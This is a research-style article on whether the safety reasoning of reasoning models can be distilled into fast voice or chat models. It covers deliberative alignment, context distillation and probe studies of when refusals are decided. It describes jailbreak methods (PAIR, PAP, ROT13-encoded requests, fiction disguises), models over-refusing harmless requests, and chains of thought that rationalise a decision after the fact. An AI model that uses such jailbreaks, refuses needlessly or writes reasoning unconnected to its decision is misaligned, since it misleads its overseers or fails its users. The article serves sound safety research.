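# Distilling deliberative safety reasoning into fast non-reasoning models

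## Why would a model have to answer without reasoning first?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, write safety policies that set out which requests a model should answer, answer in part or refuse. One way to make a model follow such a policy is to train it to recall the relevant rules and reason about them in writing before it replies. OpenAI calls this method deliberative alignment. Written reasoning takes time, though, and some products must reply almost immediately. This is why there is interest in distillation, which here means training a second, faster model to reply as the reasoning model would, without reasoning first.

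### Tokens and time

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get the next token, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

An ordinary chat model goes straight from the user's message to the first token of its reply. A fast model is a model, or a mode of one, that answers this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) argues that such a model has to choose between refusing and complying before it writes that first token, because the token already belongs to either "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". A model could begin to comply and then break off, but the paper cites earlier work in which safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply.

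A reasoning model writes text for itself before it answers. This text is its chain of thought, and the tokens in it are thinking tokens. The model generates them one after another, just as it generates the answer, so the answer cannot start until the last thinking token is out. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of thought of 300 tokens delays the answer by three seconds. Someone waiting for a written essay will hardly notice the delay, but someone talking to the model on the phone will.

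### How long can a voice assistant wait?

In conversations across ten languages, the most common pause between one speaker and the next is 0 to 200 milliseconds, a finding that Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) take as their starting point in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. People accept longer delays from machines, and one second is a fair working limit. According to the review of research in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, delays below about one second feel fluid. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an account of OpenAI's voice system, also treat a reply in under a second as what people expect.

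The language model does not get the whole second. In a voice agent built as a chain of separate programs, as *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets it out, the wait is a sum:

time to first audio = detecting that the caller has finished + finishing the transcript + the language model's first output + synthesising the first sound + playback delay

*HEART* sets a design target of roughly 500 milliseconds for the language model's share of the response time. At 100 tokens a second, the model could generate fifty thinking tokens in that time, perhaps two sentences, and only if it needed no time to read the prompt. That might be enough to name a rule, but it is not enough to weigh one rule against another.

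Actual products often exceed the limit. Popoca Moran and colleagues had three voice agents negotiate freight rates in Spanish, played each the same recorded lines, and timed the wait from the listener's side. The median was about 2.4 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-Live and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two agents assembled from separate parts. GPT-Live started to answer 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped, which matches OpenAI's published figure. Most of the remaining delay was the audio's round trip through OpenAI's service. A product that is already over the limit has less room for thinking tokens, even if callers put up with waits of more than a second. In the same tests, a single call to an outside tool added about a second more.

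Many of today's real-time voice models can reason before they speak, but this delays their replies. When OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, it let developers choose among five levels of reasoning, from minimal to "xhigh", and made low the default to balance reasoning against delay. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live starts to speak after 0.96 seconds at its minimal setting and after 2.99 seconds at its high one, while its score on a set of spoken reasoning questions rises from 71.3% to 96.6%.

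Newer designs avoid the deadline by reasoning while they speak. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking does this and can open with a phrase like "let me check that". Artificial Analysis lists it at 97.7% on the same questions with a first sound after 1.35 seconds, and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 98.5% after 0.81 seconds, though the first sound may not be the start of an answer.

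In OpenAI's design, GPT-Live listens and speaks continuously and hands harder questions to a larger model in the background. That larger model was GPT-5.5 when *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) described the design. Since September, developers have been able to pair GPT-Live with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). GPT-Live can keep the conversation going for a moment, but Uberti and Malkani admit that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response".

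Delegating requests to a reasoning model still leaves part of the safety problem with the voice model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that the voice model has its own safety training, and that delegated work reflects the training of whichever model does it. So the reasoning model's training protects a caller only if the voice model passes the request on, and it may not pass on a request that looks innocent. Automatic checks during the conversation add further protection. OpenAI ran its published evaluations with delegation available, so they give no separate score for the voice model alone.

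Developers also limit reasoning to save money, since most requests do not need thinking tokens. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, combines a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Google sells the plain version of Gemini 3.8 Live for high-volume use at low cost, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page. Even if voice systems eventually hide every pause, many users will still be talking to a model that thinks little or not at all.

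### How one model learns from another

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant with two main kinds of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts and good replies, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of the good reply more probable. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises the sum of −log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where q is the probability the model gives to the next token of the good reply. The model learns to imitate only what is in the collection.

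In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader only has to recognise a better reply, so nobody has to write a perfect one. OpenAI uses this method to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer. The models try different strategies and learn to notice their own mistakes.

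In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal states of a teacher model, which is usually larger or has had more training. For example, DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate around 800,000 samples. It then used supervised fine-tuning on those samples to produce much smaller students, including models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the teacher had gone through reinforcement learning with a dedicated safety grader, while no such training is on record for the students. Any caution the students have beyond that of their original models would have to come from the teacher's text.

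Another 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-8B, skipped reinforcement learning and learned from a much larger model in the same family through both off-policy and on-policy distillation. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher corrects, so training addresses the mistakes the student actually makes. But Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1's students are still reasoning models, because they learned to write out their reasoning as well as their answers. A fast student has to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The simplest way to train one is answer-only distillation, which deletes the teacher's chain of thought and fine-tunes the student on the final answers.

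### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers measure two kinds of mistake to see whether a student model has learned the policy. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that it complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

Suppose four invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Mistakes in 200 |
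|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Nervous | 4% | 30% | 34 |
| Discerning | 6% | 5% | 11 |

Judged by attack success alone, the model that refuses everything is perfect and the nervous model beats the discerning one, which is an absurd ranking for anyone who wants to use these models. The total in the last column is not the right measure either, since one harmful answer may matter far more than one needless refusal. An evaluation therefore has to report both the attack success rate and the rate of needless refusals. This is more pressing with distillation, because a student that has learned only to refuse will look successful if attack success is the only measure.

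Company documents do not always use these names. OpenAI, for example, reports "not_unsafe", the share of replies that do not break its policy. This is roughly 100% minus the attack success rate, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Both rates also depend on what counts as complying, because a model can agree to a request and still give a useless answer. The StrongREJECT grader, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, therefore scores each reply from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply is.

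### Hard cases

Openly harmful requests are easy to spot, and current models mostly handle them. In 2025, OpenAI found that models had nearly solved its older test set of forbidden requests, so the set no longer showed differences between them. OpenAI then built a harder set from long conversations. Differences are more likely to appear on four kinds of hard cases, where the right response isn't obvious from the wording of the request.

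A user can disguise a request for lock-picking instructions by asking for a short story in which an old locksmith teaches an apprentice to open a neighbour's front door, with every movement of the tools described accurately.

A dual-use request has both good and bad uses, and its wording doesn't show which the user intends. For example, a worried customer or a thief could equally well ask, "How do thieves get past the login codes that banks send by text message?"

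In a multi-turn case, the problem is the combination of messages, not any single one. For example, a user asks what banks check when a customer phones, later mentions a sister's date of birth and address, and then asks for help with what to say on a call to the sister's bank.

The last kind is the reverse, a harmless request that sounds alarming. For example, a photographer might ask, "What is the best way to shoot a newborn in low light?"

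The tests a company writes for itself tend to be cleaner than real use. For GPT-Live, OpenAI made one set of prompts from its policies and another from recordings that users had agreed to share. It cautions that good results on the policy-based set show that training works for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but may not carry over to real use, where requests are more ambiguous, conversations run longer and some users persist.

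Refusing the dual-use question about login codes leaves the worried customer without help, while answering in full could give a thief a script. A safe completion helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the dangerous detail. It would explain that thieves often call posing as the bank and persuade people to read the code aloud, and advise never doing so, but it would not write out what the thief says. OpenAI moved its GPT-5 models to this approach because training built around refusal was brittle when users obscured their intent, and because a yes-or-no boundary works badly in fields such as biology and computer security. In OpenAI's comparisons with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, safety improved, especially on dual-use requests, the remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were more helpful overall.

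This is harder for a student model than learning when to refuse, because the model has to work out which parts of a topic it can safely answer. It also makes the two rates less reliable, since a grader that can only choose "complied" or "refused" has no suitable label for a good partial answer.

### What the student has to take over

Write x for the conversation so far, z for the teacher's chain of thought and y for its answer. The teacher first produces z from x, then y from x and z together. Averaged over all the chains of thought it might write, its behaviour is

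p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over z.

The student answers from q(y | x) without writing any reasoning z. Training must bring q close enough to the teacher's distribution p that the student's rates of attack success and over-refusal stay near the teacher's, on both easy and hard cases and on requests unlike those in the training data. A q that matches p always exists mathematically, but a fast model may be unable to compute it, and the available training may not produce it.

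Much depends on what the teacher's reasoning contributed. It may have supplied knowledge of the policy, for instance that it allows a general account of a fraud but not a usable script. It may have supplied skill in applying the policy, such as recognizing that the locksmith story is a request for instructions presented as fiction. Or it may have supplied the extra computation that written steps provide. A fast model with 40 layers performs 40 operations in sequence between the end of the prompt and the first token of its reply. A reasoning model that writes 300 thinking tokens passes each one through the same 40 layers, and each can build on the ones before it, so the model can perform up to 12,000 operations in sequence. In the case of the sister's bank, it can write down what the user already knows, then what the call is for, and draw the conclusion from those notes.

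Knowledge, skill and computation should not be equally hard to pass on. Knowledge appears in the teacher's answers, so a student trained on enough of them can learn it. Skill appears there too, but only for the disguises the examples cover, and a student that has learned to recognise those by their surface features may miss a new one. The answers don't contain the teacher's computation, so the student must fit equivalent work into its layers (internalised reasoning), find a shortcut to the same verdict, or answer without that computation.

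Yamaguchi and colleagues cite evidence that models can resist attacks better by using more computation when they answer, so the written steps probably help. It is still unclear whether a model has to do this work for every request or could do it once, in training. A student model's failures can help answer this. If it fails on plain requests, it lacks the rules. If it fails on requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, it lacks the skill to recognise them. If it knows the rules and recognises each part of a request but fails when it has to combine several, it most likely lacks computation.

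## How does reasoning-based training teach a safety policy?

In December 2024, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, the method it used to train o1 and its other early reasoning models for safety. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), it was the first known method to align reasoning models using a curated set of chains of thought. Open datasets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 later took a similar approach. Deliberative alignment has several training stages, which teach different parts of what a fast student model would have to learn.

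### The training, step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. The model can already work through a problem in writing, but it has not yet learned the safety policy.

OpenAI then collects prompts labeled by safety category. For each one, it puts the part of the policy on that category into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and because the rules are in its prompt, it tends to quote them and argue from them. For the question about login codes, it might cite the rule against usable fraud scripts and conclude that it should explain the trick only in general terms.

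Another model, the judge, also has the policy in its prompt and scores each chain of thought and answer. OpenAI discards those with low scores. This filtering helps the trained model learn to apply the policy correctly, because a chain of thought can quote the right rule and still misapply it.

Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the system prompts. Each example now consists of a user's message x, a chain of thought z and an answer y. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples, which means minimising

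−log q(z, y | x) = −log q(z | x) − log q(y | x, z)

where q is the probability the model gives to the text. The chains of thought still quote rules that no longer appear anywhere in the prompt, so the model can make those words probable only by storing the content of the rules in its weights. This is how it acquires the knowledge. It also picks up skill, since the examples show how to get from a rule to a verdict.

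The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety prompts without the policy in its prompt, the judge scores the answers using the policy, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to high scores. BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment* compares this to the usual training on human feedback, with an AI in place of the human labellers. This stage improves the model's skill and its use of the computation that thinking tokens provide.

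The judge does not grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that OpenAI selects among chains of thought only for fine-tuning. If the judge rewarded good-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well while reaching its answer in some other way.

OpenAI also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes. In the paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI concludes that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines this reasoning. This is mildly encouraging for distillation because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate text, which a student can also do, although the text OpenAI's model imitated included the reasoning.

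OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that sound alarming. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, since o1 differed from the other models in many ways, including how long it could think.

### Context distillation

Generating answers with instructions in the prompt, then training on those answers with the instructions removed, is an older technique called context distillation. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a long prompt of sample conversations that made a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but the prompt took up space in every new conversation. They therefore trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved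 with it. For a prompt C and a text X, they minimised

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ q(X) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the new model q gives every text the same probability without the prompt as the old model p₀ gave it with the prompt.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) gave a model instructions and had it work on a scratch pad before giving its final answer. They then trained the model to produce that answer from the question alone, without the scratch pad.

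OpenAI trains its model without the instructions but with the reasoning, so the model has to remember the rules but can still work through them in writing. A fast student needs to be trained without the instructions or the reasoning.

### The ROT13 example

OpenAI illustrates the trained model's behaviour with a message in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user tells o1 to answer the encoded request in plain text without printing the decoded message.

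The chain of thought begins with a computational step, decoding the message. The model writes out substitutions (J becomes W, u becomes h, n becomes a, g becomes t) until it has the whole text. The user is asking for the best untraceable way to take payments on a porn site, so that the police can't find them. The scrambled letters don't resemble anything in a safety policy, but once the model has written the message out in English, it can treat the request like any other.

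The model then applies the policy. It writes that running a porn site may be legal but that the user wants to avoid detection by the police, and that it must not give advice that facilitates wrongdoing. The model has to retrieve its knowledge of this rule from its weights because the policy is not in the prompt.

The model still has to resolve a conflict, because the user has told it to complete the request. It reasons that doing so would mean giving the forbidden advice, and that the user has probably encoded the message to get round the policy. Recognising the user's instruction as part of the trick takes skill. The model concludes that it must refuse, and answers only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

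In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this chain of thought rather slow and square, though he agreed that it gets the right answer for the right reason. He also cautioned that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) designed for models that don't reason this way, and that new ones might target the chain of thought itself.

A fast model would have to do all of this before its first token. ROT13 is a fairly easy test because each letter can be decoded independently, so a model could do much of the decoding in parallel while it reads the prompt. It would still have to understand the decoded sentence, find the relevant rule and resolve the conflict in its remaining layers.

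### What do labels leave out?

Without its chain of thought, the ROT13 example is a line of scrambled letters followed by a one-sentence refusal. A student model could fit it perfectly by learning to refuse every encoded request.

OpenAI makes a more general version of this argument against earlier safety training, including Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge replies against written principles. The principles determine which replies count as good, but the model being trained learns only from the resulting labels. OpenAI writes that "knowledge of the specifications themselves is thereby lost to the model". The model has to infer the rules from examples, which takes more data and puts the boundaries in the wrong places.

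A large enough set of labels reveals a good deal about the rules behind it, but it still leaves much about them uncertain. Suppose a student model sees ten refusals to write phone scripts for defrauding bank customers. The rule could forbid scripts for fraud, scripts for phone calls, or anything about banks, and all three fit the data. A chain of thought would show which rule applied.

If OpenAI is right, a student that never sees the reasoning should do well on requests close to its training examples, but on unfamiliar requests it should make both kinds of mistake, refusing some harmless requests and complying with some harmful ones. The student in this example might refuse to help a bank write a script for its own call centre, then write a fraud script about a missed parcel delivery. More varied examples would narrow the range of policies the student could infer. Safe completions would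 help more than refusals, because a partial answer shows where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable help lies.

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, supports part of this. It found that models trained simply to refuse harmful requests come to rely on shortcuts that fail against unfamiliar jailbreaks. But when the researchers drew several answers to each prompt and kept the best, safety improved significantly as the number of answers grew. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't use it consistently. So, at least for plainly harmful requests, a student trained on labels may lack skill in applying its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. To address this, the researchers used context distillation to teach models to reason from written guidelines.

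*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The team fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, the ordinary chat model Llama 3 and the reasoning model Deepthought, on replies to 500 harmful requests. In one version of the data, every reply was the same bare refusal. In others, the replies included a chain of thought. The team then tested the models with two jailbreak methods. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers it. In PAP, the request comes with a persuasive false pretext. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

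| Training | Llama 3, PAIR | Llama 3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from brief rules and cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

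In every column, attacks succeeded less often against models trained on bare refusals than against models trained on reasoning from detailed rules. On Deepthought, bare refusals also beat every other method by a wide margin. But the models trained on them became much less helpful and refused harmless requests indiscriminately, which attack success doesn't measure.

This fits OpenAI's prediction of badly placed boundaries, though it is a harsh test of training on labels. The models saw 500 harmful requests, all paired with the same refusal, and no examples of requests they should help with. Answer-only distillation from a good teacher would also include helpful answers and safe completions, so a fairer test would remove the reasoning and keep the rest of the data the same.

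### Rules or precedents?

Jin and colleagues mainly studied how to write the policy. They compare detailed rules to statutes and worked examples to court precedents. Suppose an instructor wants students to practise attacking a simple website that the class hosts. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would forbid this, while a model that had seen similar cases might base its answer on whether the instructor controls the target and whether the code would work on real sites.

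The first experiment put the policy in the prompt, without any training, and told the models to reason about it before answering. One version of the policy was a set of detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm. The other was a brief instruction, such as "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", together with some cases. All the models became less helpful with the detailed rules. One likely reason is that the rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

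The effect on jailbreaks depended on the model. With detailed rules in the prompt, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 56% against Deepthought, but rose from 44% to 78% against Llama 3 and from 34% to 59% against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Brief rules with cases worked somewhat better than detailed rules on all three models, but both Llama models were still more vulnerable than with no policy. The evidence is weak because Deepthought was the only reasoning model and was much more vulnerable to begin with. But it suggests that having the policy in the prompt helps little if the model can't reason about it well, which may be why OpenAI starts with a model that can already reason.

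Cases also did better in training, as the table shows. Jin and colleagues built on this by adding reinforcement learning, and called the result case-augmented deliberative alignment, or CADA. The model trains on harmful requests and receives a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal with reasoning. A penalty keeps its outputs close to those of the original model. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, CADA cut the over-refusal rate from 12.0% to 10.9% for Llama 3 and from 11.2% to 8.8% for Deepthought. Fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning without reinforcement learning had raised the rates to 14.8% and 13.4%, respectively.

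These results are limited evidence about OpenAI's method because the experiment didn't test the full version of deliberative alignment. The models that learned from detailed rules had only the fine-tuning stage, while CADA also used reinforcement learning. The case-based prompts also had shorter rules, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adding cases from the benefit of shortening the rules. Even with CADA, 76% of PAIR attacks on Deepthought still succeeded.

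The preference for cases is still encouraging for fast models, because their training data already consists of cases. However, answer-only distillation provides only the verdict for each case, whereas Jin and colleagues' models were given the reasons as well.

### Where the rules run out

Mowshowitz's main objection to deliberative alignment starts from the fact that people can write rules and collect precedents only for situations they have thought of. He accepts that the method works well for what he calls mundane safety, which is deciding which chat requests to answer. But he worries that OpenAI might rely on it for much more capable systems, and treat alignment as a matter of "avoiding technically breaking specified-in-English rules". He compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. That is good advice if the person already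 agrees with the manual's authors about what is right and the manual captures this precisely, but otherwise it may make things worse.

A reader commenting on his post raised a version of the problem that is closer to everyday requests. If a rule forbids X, how small must the chance of an answer leading to X be before a model may give that answer? Dual-use requests nearly always raise this question. For example, some of the people who ask how thieves get past login codes are thieves, and a rule against helping thieves doesn't specify what proportion of thieves would justify refusing everyone.

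OpenAI concedes some of this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). The Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and covers much more than safety. OpenAI calls techniques like deliberative alignment helpful but "not a complete solution" to models generalising in unintended ways, and doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Like Jin and colleagues, it draws a comparison with law, where a constitution can't anticipate every case, so governments also need rulings on particular ones. But it also defends specific rules, because a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and a rule can compress many judgment calls into guidance that leads to similar answers for similar prompts.

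OpenAI came closest to replying to Mowshowitz on October 29, 2026, when it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new text keeps the firm limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

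OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect its revised model guidelines and is exploring training methods that would help them internalise the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) remains unconvinced by the revision, which he considers similar to the old version in philosophy and practice. He still sees the five values as rules of action, and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI had said in March that its examples are usually near an important decision boundary, which is where they are most useful to a student model.

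If OpenAI does move its training towards judgment, the policy may be harder for fast models to follow. A specific rule is a judgment that someone has already made, so applying it can take little reasoning when answering. An instruction to consider foreseeable consequences leaves the judgment to the model, and a fast model has to make it without writing out its reasoning first.

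## Does the written reasoning change the safety decision?

A reasoning model usually writes its reasons before refusing a request, but it may have decided to refuse before writing any of them. A decision made that early comes from a single pass through the layers at the end of the prompt, which a fast model also makes. If most safety decisions are made this way, a fast model loses little by skipping the reasoning.

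This argument from early decision rests on a testable claim. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran the most direct tests so far, on four reasoning models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. They left out several older sets of harmful prompts because the more cautious models already refused nearly everything in them. Four classifiers judged each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three agreed.

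### Predicting the verdict from the first thinking token

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from hidden states. Ri and colleagues took the last layer's hidden state at the first thinking token, h₀, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would eventually refuse:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h₀ + b)

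The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a probability. The team always tested the probe on prompts that were not in its training data.

Across the four models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliances, ranged from 76% to 88%. A probe that always predicted the more common outcome would get 50%.

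A second probe, given only the text of the first token, did little better than chance. The 2026 paper *First Token Matters* helps explain why. It found that when thinking starts, words like "Okay" displace words like "Sorry" in a model's deep layers, even if the model goes on to refuse.

A probe may be able to predict a decision before the model has made it. The probe might be detecting how dangerous a request looks, which would make refusal likely but not certain. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that recognising danger and committing to refuse are separate events. A danger signal appeared while the model was still reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and for none of 20 harmless ones. A refusal signal mostly appeared only once the model began to write. With some other requests, the danger signal appeared but the model answered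 anyway.

Ri and colleagues' probe also works within the set of harmful requests, so it detects more than the difference between harmful and harmless ones. But it could be relying on how blatant each harmful request is. To find out whether the reasoning affects the decision, researchers have to interfere with the reasoning.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, as well as keeping it whole. From each version they sampled eight final answers. If a share q of those answers were refusals, the version scored

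4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average of these scores is the continuation variance. If every answer were a coin flip, it would be 0.875. For all four models it was already below 0.2 after 20% of the chain, and it fell further as the chain grew. A value of 0.2 is roughly what one would see if 19 out of 20 answers always agreed. The team concluded that the rest of the chain mostly continues in the direction set by its opening.

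However, chains that vary widely could produce the same average. The continuation variance would also be about 0.2 if the verdict were 50/50 after 23% of the shortened chains and fully determined after the rest. Even 20% of a chain of thought also includes some reasoning. In a 300-token chain it would be 60 tokens, while a fast model writes none.

For fast models, the more important comparison is between thinking and not thinking at all. The team sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and compared the majority verdicts. The verdict was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. The table shows each model's error rates with thinking on and the main effect of turning it on.

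| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Main effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Complies more |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Complies more |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Complies more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | Refuses more |

Thinking did not make any model better at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. It made three models more likely to answer both kinds of request, and made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to answer either. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their normal stopping point changed little.

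This is fairly strong evidence that thinking doesn't make these models better judges, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference, since up to 30% of verdicts changed. The condition without thinking is also an imperfect stand-in for a fast model. A model trained to think first may do worse than usual when it has to answer at once. On the other hand, *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that models with both a thinking and a non-thinking mode still do some reasoning when thinking is turned off, which would make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it should.

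### Do changes of mind matter?

Chains of thought often contain what looks like deliberation. For example, a model may write that a request seems dangerous, then that the user may be a researcher, then that it should refuse. Ri and colleagues tested whether such reversals affect the outcome. They generated four chains for each of 500 prompts and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Wherever the leaning reversed, they cut the chain just before and just after the reversal and sampled 100 answers from each version.

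Only 15% to 34% of the chains contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three-quarters of the swings came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the written reasoning was still going back and forth after the outcome had settled.

More encouragingly, between 87% and 98% of the swings that had an effect moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. The models can evidently change their verdict by reasoning, but they rarely do. Depending on the model, there was one effective swing for every five to eleven chains.

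### Prompts where the chain decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied where reasoning models refuse and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the chain of thought causally influences refusal. They generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. They compared how much the StrongREJECT scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that shared a chain.

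When the reasoning chain was held fixed, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 for the 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so that model's verdict is almost certain once it has written its reasoning.

The two studies' measurements are compatible. A standard deviation of 0.045 is very low. It would result if the model refused 9% of prompts half the time and fully complied with them the other half, and the outcome never varied for any other prompt. So for most prompts GPT-OSS-20B reaches the same verdict whichever chain it writes, as expected if it decides early, and for a minority the verdict depends on the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues add that a model could also decide during the chain and still reach the same verdict every time. Their test would not distinguish this from an early decision.

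To find which parts of the chain affect the verdict, they selected prompts for which different chains led to opposite verdicts, and regenerated the rest of the chain after each sentence. In DeepSeek's student, the first sentence often determined the verdict. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the chain opened with the model trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98. When it opened with the model writing that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, the score was 0. The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in another student of DeepSeek-R1.

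This also fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the first 20% of a chain usually determines the outcome, since that portion includes the first sentence. But the model was hardly deliberating, because its verdict on the same request depended on how it happened to phrase its opening. A fast student would lose nothing of value by skipping this step. It could even be more consistent than its teacher if developers trained it only on the verdicts that the policy supports.

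GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, formed its verdict gradually over the chain of thought on the prompts selected for it. OpenAI trained this model with deliberative alignment, while DeepSeek's student only learned to imitate its teacher's text. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to write as if it were deliberating without fully teaching it to deliberate, although the two models also differ in size.

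Ri and colleagues describe the written reasoning as largely rationalisation after the fact. That seems right for most prompts, but too strong for those where GPT-OSS-20B's decision isn't settled before the reasoning begins.

### A late change

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that seems to contradict the idea that models decide early whether to refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a probe to tell refusals of plainly harmful requests from ordinary helpful replies, then applied it at every point in a model's chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the chain, much as it did in well-aligned ones. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the thinking, and the model complied. Well-aligned models, including versions of Phi and Qwen3, showed little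 or no drop.

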